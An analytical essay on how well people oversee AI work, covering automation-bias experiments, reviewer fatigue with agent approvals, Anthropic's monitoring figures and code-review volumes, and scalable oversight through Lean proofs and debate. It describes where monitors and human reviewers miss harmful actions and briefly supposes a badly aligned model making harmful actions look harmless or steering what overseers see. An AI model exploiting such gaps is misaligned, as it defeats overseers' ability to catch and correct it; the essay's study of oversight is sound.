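People who oversee AI usually see its answer, or see that it flagged nothing, before they form their own view. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice.

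Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people use a computer aid in a simulated flight task. Some participants had an aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments. Participants with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than those without it. They also followed wrong instructions from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning* quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

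In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed medicines on a simulated system that could warn them of mistakes. With correct warnings, they overlooked 38% to 47% fewer mistakes than with no warnings, depending on the difficulty of the task. When the system was wrong, they overlooked 25% to 33% more mistakes than with no system. They also accepted more than half of its false warnings.

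*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known recent experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
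|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers exaggerate what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's health depended on the answers in the experiment. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The experiment also compares readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, rather than to readings made without any, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions made the task easier.

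In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a real AI system. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%. But when the AI had wrongly marked a healthy case, they correctly cleared 39% of such cases, up from 21% unaided. So they looked less carefully where the AI had marked nothing, but they didn't obey it blindly. The sample was small, and the AI was wrong in almost half of the cases because Taib and colleagues had chosen them that way.

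Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who doesn't.

### The Swedish mammography trial

These experiments are small and mostly artificial, and a large trial in real clinics gave a much better result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI group, a system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions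 of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

With AI, screening detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, a possible sign of less careful reading, were no more common with AI. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with it and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

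About eight women in every 1,000 had cancer, which is rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. So good detection of rare targets is possible, even for people who read mammograms all day. If reviewers of the 10,000 agent actions performed as well as the Swedish radiologists who used AI, they would catch eight of the ten failures and raise about 150 false alarms instead of 500.

Other medical studies had similar results. Sánchez describes a trial of AI assistance during colonoscopies with 685 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not. RSNA (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas.

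The human standard AI has to beat is also lower than one might expect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. Over a 39-month follow-up, the AI alone detected 54.1% of cancers and the human 43.7%, though the AI raised slightly more false alarms.

The Swedish result is compatible with Taib and colleagues' finding. Suppose an AI system marks 90 of every 100 cancers. If radiologists find 85% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the unmarked ones, they find about 80 in total, more than the 74 that the Swedish radiologists found unaided. But they miss six of the ten cancers that the AI missed, compared with about three if they had worked without AI. A screening programme is right to care about the total, but someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes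 has to care about those ten, and the trial's headline figures don't show how well radiologists did on them.

### Approving what agents do

The evidence on approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents is more recent and much weaker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it can't show how often careless approval does no harm.

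People may also approve quickly for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading routine requests so they could watch for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of limited attention.

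One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. This protects users only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of current systems which found that many make users choose between repeatedly approving actions and trusting an automated reviewer they can't inspect.

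Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how asking too often could make a system less safe. An automated guard screens an agent's actions and sends the riskier ones to a person, who catches every dangerous action at first but starts to tire after a certain number of cases:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases the reviewer has seen, C is the number they can handle before tiring, and r is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. If C is 25, r falls to 60% by the 45th case and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

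If the guard sends too little, it lets dangerous actions through by itself. If it sends too much, harmless cases use up the attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which called for human approval or should never have run:

| Cases before tiring (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
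|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Adding review capacity helps more than choosing the right share of cases to send for review. A reviewer who can handle 50 cases and receives all of them lets fewer dangerous actions through than one who can handle 25 and receives the ideal share.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet measured for people who approve agents' actions. The formula also does not account for reviewers recovering from fatigue. Three fresh reviewers who could each handle 50 cases would get through all 125 without tiring, and sending everything would then be the safest policy. The model is therefore a good argument against sending more cases to a reviewer who is already tired, but not against human review in general.

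A reviewer also needs to know what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Real reviewers may differ more or less than this, but if they differ even half as much, some apparent misses are disagreements about what is dangerous.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

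Short shifts are the best-supported remedy. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in performance on Mackworth's test, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped a great deal. A company that needs people to watch agents live could easily rotate them every half hour. Breaks relieve tiredness, but people also miss rare targets because they don't expect to find any.

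Planting errors is meant to counter the expectation that errors will be rare, and the results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets, but also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each case.

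A company would also have to plant many errors to make failures seem common. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, it would need to add about 1,100 fake harmful actions before real and fake ones together made up a tenth of what the reviewer sees. Filtering out safe actions has a similar problem. Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that removing half of all mammograms would only raise the share with cancer from 0.4% to 0.8%. To raise the share of harmful agent actions from 0.1% to 10%, a filter would have to remove 99% of all actions without removing any of the harmful ones.

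Planted errors are more useful than a count of flags for measuring reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues also suggest. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for that kind of error is probably between 50% and 70%. This test would reveal a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 60%, which a count of flags would hide.

In flight simulations, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, according to *Check the box!*. So did telling them about the bias and encouraging them to check the system's output. Telling Mackworth's subjects to pay attention didn't help, perhaps because it gave them nothing specific to do. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots working alone.

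Training and explanations have done less well. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who received only unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested whether people would reject bad advice more often if they could see the reasons for it. Participants followed wrong advice 61% of the time when they saw the reasons and 51% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

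Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't stop them from deferring to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed some ratings because they noticed something they had overlooked, and about as many because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. An early answer does leave a record of the disagreement, which someone else can follow up.

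### Skills after months of using AI

The experiments so far measure people while they work with AI. There is little direct evidence on Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use, which concerns how people perform when they have to work without AI. The main study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of about a fifth.

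This could be deskilling, but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's prompts, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

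If the effect is real, a hospital can benefit from AI while its staff get worse at working without it. A hospital may accept that loss of skill if its AI almost never fails, but the loss matters more to a company that relies on its engineers to take over when an agent goes wrong.

### Which kinds of AI oversight resemble the trial

Sánchez suggests that AI helped in mammography and colonoscopy because the system pointed to a particular spot, and the doctor could easily check it by looking there. But when a system gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently.

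By this standard, a programmer who judges an AI critic's comments on particular lines of code is in a similar position to the Swedish radiologists, because the evidence stays on the screen and the programmer can test the comment. A safety team that reads recorded sessions in which software has marked suspicious passages is also in a similar position, especially if two people read the riskiest ones. These teams can reasonably hope to detect most failures of the kinds their software marks.

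Watching an agent in real time for hours in case it does something wrong is much closer to the clock test, and companies should expect detection to fall within half an hour. Approving a long series of almost always harmless requests is more like Wolfe's search task, because the person has to answer each request but has learned to expect nothing harmful.

A company can often turn one kind of job into the other, for instance by recording sessions and reviewing the marked parts later, if the agent can't do irreversible damage in the meantime. But screening programmes follow up the women they clear, so they eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, while most companies don't follow up the agent actions they approve. Companies also face a danger that radiologists don't, which is that a badly aligned model might make harmful actions look harmless. The failures that matter most could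 then be the ones the software leaves unmarked, where readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues did worse with AI than without it.

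## How much AI work people actually check

The most detailed figures on how much AI work people see come from Anthropic, which published data on its internal agents in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on the company's most-used internal platform, Business Today reports. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month.

Anthropic has an automated monitor check every action before it takes effect. A second monitor goes over the transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000 for further review. About 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers.

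### Fifty cases a week

At that rate, people received about 220 cases in August, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. They saw a larger share of the decisions than that, because one case can contain many. If each case contained 1,000 decisions, people would have seen about 220,000 of the billion, or one in 4,500.

The share of transcripts that people see depends on how many the second monitor flags. If it flagged 100,000 a week, people would see one in 2,000 of those. Since the monitor flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, there would be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people would see one in every one to two million. If it flagged 10,000 a week, both shares would be ten times as large but still very small.

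These calculations cover only the cases that the monitoring system sends to people. Anthropic's employees also see some of what their own agents do and review some of the code, so people look at a larger share of the agents' work than these calculations include.

People couldn't check every decision. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, which is a month's work for more than 17,000 people. But 50 cases a week is far fewer than people could review. If each case takes an hour, one or two employees can handle 50, and about a dozen could handle 500. The low number may mean that few cases deserve a person's time or that Anthropic's threshold for escalation is too high, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has run out of reviewers.

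Sending many more cases to people risks burning them out. Computer security analysts already get more alerts than they can handle. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout.

### What the monitors miss

Anthropic's first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in August. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor rarely catches it when they do. Assuming every block was correct, roughly 2,400 harmful decisions got through in August if the monitor catches 90% of them, which is about the share OpenAI's AI reviewer caught in tests on artificial cases. If it catches half, about 21,000 got through.

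Anthropic has estimated how much is missed by another of its monitors, which has Claude assess each conversation with a user right after replying. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on one model, the monitor catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't count harmful conversations that both systems miss, which matters because AI judges often make the same mistakes.

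People could provide a more independent check by reading a random sample of the agent transcripts that no monitor flagged. If they read 50 a week and found no harm, after six weeks they could rule out a rate of harm above about 1%, as with the sample of 300 code changes. But the second monitor flags only 0.1% to 0.2% of transcripts, so the unflagged ones could still include five to ten times as many harmful transcripts as it flags. To rule out even an equal number, people would have to read 1,500 to 3,000 transcripts without finding harm. That would take between seven months and a little over a year at 50 a week, or three to six weeks with ten times as many readers. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could do some of this reading.

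Checks also need to be fast, because a person who reads a transcript the next day can't prevent the damage. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Automated checks can act in time, but Anthropic found that classifiers that screen a model's output as it appears can raise the cost of running AI by more than 20%.

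### Six agent hours for every human hour

Most human checking happens earlier, when employees review their own agents' work. *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic*, a study by two of the company's economists and two outside researchers, gives some idea of how little attention they can give each agent. It draws on internal data and 17 interviews with employees. By August, agents worked six times as many hours as the people directing them, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

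TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times their earlier level and contracts per legal employee to 3.1 times. If legal employees' hours stayed the same, they now have less than a third as much time for each contract. Employees' time in meetings also rose by a median of 20%.

Research on people who control several robots offers a rule of thumb for how many agents one person can keep busy:

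agents per person ≈ unattended running time / attention time + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes by itself and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. While it runs, the person can attend to four others, so one person can manage five agents. If each agent ran for 40 minutes and still needed only five minutes of attention, one person could manage nine. But if the longer run produced twice as much work and took ten minutes to review, the number would still be five.

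Agents' longest runs are getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If each run needed five minutes of a person's attention, that increase would let one person manage ten agents instead of six. If review time grew in proportion, to nine minutes, the number would stay at six. Longer runs therefore help most when people can check the result without reading everything, for instance by running a test.

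The formula also helps to interpret the employment study's finding, reported by TechRadar, that Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. An engineer with 20 of the agents described above would need 100 minutes to get round them all, so each agent would run for 20 minutes and wait for 80, even if the engineer never took a break. But an engineer who started a single agent and then went to a long meeting would produce the same figure. The first engineer has too little attention for the work, while the second could have given the agent more to do before leaving.

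The 80% figure also depends on how Anthropic counts waiting. An agent that works for four hours and then sits in an open session for 16 hours overnight has waited 80% of the time. The figure covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that run without a person present, which may get the least human attention. The 80% is good evidence that AI is often ready before people are, but weak evidence that those people are overloaded.

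The study is also limited because Anthropic makes the tool it is studying, and its staff probably use AI more than almost anyone else. The company has tripled in size within a year, so growth may explain some of the changes. The study cautions that more code isn't necessarily better code and that much of what Anthropic does can't be copied across the economy.

### Why review queues grow so suddenly

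When agents finish faster than people can review, their work has to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how long. Suppose code changes arrive at random, some take longer to read than others, and one person reviews them in order. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

total time = review time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. A reviewer in the imaginary company described earlier needs 24 minutes per change, so 20 changes fill an eight-hour day:

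| Utilisation | Changes arriving per day | Multiple of review time | Total time, in working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 99% | 19.8 | 100 | 40 hours |

Going from 18 changes a day to almost 20 is an increase of only 10%, but it lengthens the delay from half a day to a full working week. A reviewer can't save idle minutes for when five changes arrive at once. A reviewer working at 90% of capacity still has some spare time to catch up, but one at 99% has almost none. Above 100%, the queue grows for as long as work keeps arriving at that rate.

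Better organisation can shorten the delays. If ten reviewers at 90% utilisation share a single queue instead of keeping separate ones, the average total time falls from four hours to about 40 minutes. Sharing requires reviewers to understand one another's code, and it doesn't help once work arrives faster than the ten together can read it.

Reading faster works even better, so reviewers are strongly tempted to do it. If a reviewer who is busy 99% of the time spends 12 minutes on each change instead of 24, the average time to get a change reviewed, including the wait, falls from 40 hours to 24 minutes. Colleagues notice straight away that the queue has gone, but may take months to realize that the reviewer is missing more bugs.

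Anthropic responded to its own review bottleneck with the automated reviewer that would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This figure is more informative than the number of flags raised by the agent monitors, because Anthropic measured the tool against failures that had already happened. But it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses among those that have not yet caused an incident, or how many false alarms the tool raises.

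Anthropic's June paper also reports that in April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Few people would want to read all the fixes line by line. If each took 24 minutes to read, 800 would take 320 hours, or eight working weeks. The engineer could tell much faster from the error count that the fixes had worked, but a count of one kind of error can't show whether they caused other problems.

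For a year, Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude and taking over from it less and less often. The company sees this as evidence of better code, which is plausible because success rates also rose. But staff would also make fewer corrections if they were reading less of the code. One employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

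### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence from outside the leading AI companies suggests that people are reviewing more, but less thoroughly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged into the company's code per month.

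The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Part of this increase had causes other than AI, and the paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. The company was an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limits on AI spending.

Because more people were also contributing code, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left comments less often. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

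| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, and even the number of reviews with comments grew by about two thirds. But nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. The ones people reviewed were also longer. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so reading it at five lines a minute would take 12 minutes instead of seven.

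A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, because the change is fine or the AI reviewer has already raised the obvious problems. But the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month both before and after the increase, and approved about twice as many changes without comment after it. Reviewers could probably have written more than three a month, but they had their own code to write, and the company had set a target for finished changes and none for review. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes don't need a human reviewer.

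These figures point more to faults in design and incentives than to people having reached their limit. Still, reading everything at the old standard would have taken the company's reviewers roughly five times as many hours in total, and better incentives alone would hardly have produced that much extra time.

The study also shows why spending on AI is a poor measure of how much work people have to check. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. OpenAI's researchers have also been spending far more on AI, and the finished work for people to review there has probably grown much more slowly.

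### What reversion rates miss

Most reassuringly, the code didn't visibly get worse. Developers often revert a change that causes trouble, undoing it with another pull request. These reversions made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next one or two weeks. If the extra human reviews had been preventing many serious failures, dropping them should have led to more reversions.

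But developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice half of them. They would then revert 1% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubled to 4% and developers noticed only a quarter of them, they would still revert 1%. People now read less of the code, so they may well notice a smaller share of the faults.

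Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while pull requests as a whole rose 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. Security holes can go unnoticed for years, and code that works today may be hard for the next person to change. A stable reversion rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as the paper concludes, but it is weak evidence against slow or hidden damage.

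The company could learn more by having experienced developers check a random sample of changes that were accepted without human review. If they found no more faults than in changes that people had reviewed, the company would have good reason to let the AI reviewer handle changes like these.

### Review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations, where outsiders can see who reviewed each change. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, the same share as before coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people rather than a general tendency to review AI-assisted code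 less.

The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", contributors with fleets of agents. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so part of the gap predates the agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing even got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the projects' core members. At the company that doubled its output, by contrast, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month.

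### When users approve and when they interrupt

People who use agents directly can also check an agent's work as it happens. Anthropic's autonomy study found that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

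Anthropic thinks experienced users watch the agent instead of approving each step, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of watching. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. A user who interrupts one turn in 11 may have watched the other ten closely or not at all.

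People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But people may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

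Claude makes up for some of this by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can direct people's attention to where it is most useful. They also mean the agent helps decide what its overseer looks at, which is fine if the agent can detect its own uncertainty and does not conceal problems.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the numbers support its argument. Even a rule covering only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, would require many reviewers. In the study, about 0.8% of customers' agent actions appeared to be irreversible. If Anthropic's own agents acted irreversibly at the same rate,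 their billion decisions in August would have included eight million such actions. Approving each one in a minute would have kept more than 800 people busy full time. Most of those actions would be as harmless as an ordinary email, so the company would want software to pick out the dangerous ones, and it would then need to know how many the software misses.

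## Whether people can judge work they could not do themselves

More reviewers and more time help only if the reviewers can tell good work from bad. That depends largely on whether there is an easy, reliable way to check the work. There is one for a finished sudoku, but not for a plan to reform a health service or a claim that a new AI model is safe.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for people overseeing work they could not do themselves. In a language such as Lean, people or AI systems write a proof as computer code, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof's length hardly matters, and nobody needs to understand it. The program rejects a wrong proof even if people would find it persuasive.

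The classification of finite simple groups shows how useful this could be. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem is that each one either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof runs to some 15,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. No single person could easily check it all. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, discusses the role of trust and consensus in the project.

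In a 2024 online discussion in the Lean community, one member thought the proof was so long that getting people to translate it into Lean would be hopeless, and proposed it as a challenge for AI. By 2026, AI was writing very long Lean proofs of other results.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. If a mistake in the code defined the list of groups so loosely that it included every group, Lean would accept a proof that every finite simple group is on the list, and the theorem would be true but worthless. Readers also have to check the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification in Lean without proving it, and adds an axiom that lets the user declare any statement proved. This is convenient for writing down a theorem, but a finished proof that relied on the axiom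 could not be trusted, because the axiom would also let Lean accept that 1 = 2.

Reading the definitions and axioms is far less work than reading the proof, but it can take real expertise. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Lean version of the proof has about a million lines. At five lines a minute, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read it.

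Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how a committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and, on 10 November, declared themselves satisfied. The model had also written a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, which the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand".

Interpreting the word "exists" in OpenAI's announcement took expert knowledge. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a physics blog post, criticized the announcement for not defining the word and at first suggested that the proof might cover only a small volume of space. An update said that OpenAI did seem to be claiming the stronger result, for unlimited space. Lean would accept a correct proof of either result, so someone who knows the physics has to say which one the problem asks for.

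Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI also made its outside experts responsible for crediting the people whose ideas the models drew on. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so the committee has to make sure he gets proper credit. A proof checker can't help with this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

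A checked proof can also come with a misleading explanation. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem holds either way, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works probably learned a different argument.

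Computer-checked proof is the strongest evidence for scalable oversight, because the check works just as well when the AI is far more capable than the overseer. It also weakens the argument that slow people will hold AI back, at least in mathematics, where a result no longer has to wait years for referees. But the method needs a goal that somebody can state exactly. A programmer can do this for sorting a list, but nobody has written a formal statement of "this model will not deceive the people who use it".

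### Questioning a single AI adviser

Most work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can, so overseers have to weigh evidence, often with help from an AI system they can't fully trust. Researchers study this problem with a design called sandwiching. They choose a task that the AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI, and the researchers then compare those answers with the experts'.

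*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, and the results were encouraging. On 100 exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge, people got 57% right by themselves and the best automated method got 66%. People who could question the AI in a chat got 75%, though a committee of experts would probably get about 90%. On questions about long stories with a five-minute limit, people got 49%, the AI got 67% and the two together got 77%. Participants learned to trust the AI on facts but not on arithmetic. They asked about each possible answer separately and requested quotations that they could look up in the story.

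Each of these human results comes from four people. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who did much better than the others without help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which someone overseeing truly new work never does. Their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, faster than their accuracy, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

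Later studies have not consistently found such a gain. *READY or Not* (2026) cites research in which people and AI working together did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. The result depended on how the interaction was designed and on the reviewer's expertise. A human check may therefore add nothing when the AI is the stronger partner.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a recent success in law. People reviewed cases in which one side could win because the other had not responded. With an AI assistant that cited its evidence, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate across 204 paired comparisons, and faster. A citation lets a reviewer quickly check one passage instead of searching at length through documents. This result supports both scalable oversight and the design view, since the help came from AI but worked because people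 could easily check it.

### Debate with human judges

A single adviser may argue well for the wrong answer, and debate adds a second adviser who is meant to point that out. The best-known result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges couldn't. The judges got 60% right with no help and 78% with a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to defend the wrong answer half the time. With a debate they got 88% right, about the same as people who have read the story.

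Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive and tested the effect on AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer debate to a single adviser as models improve.

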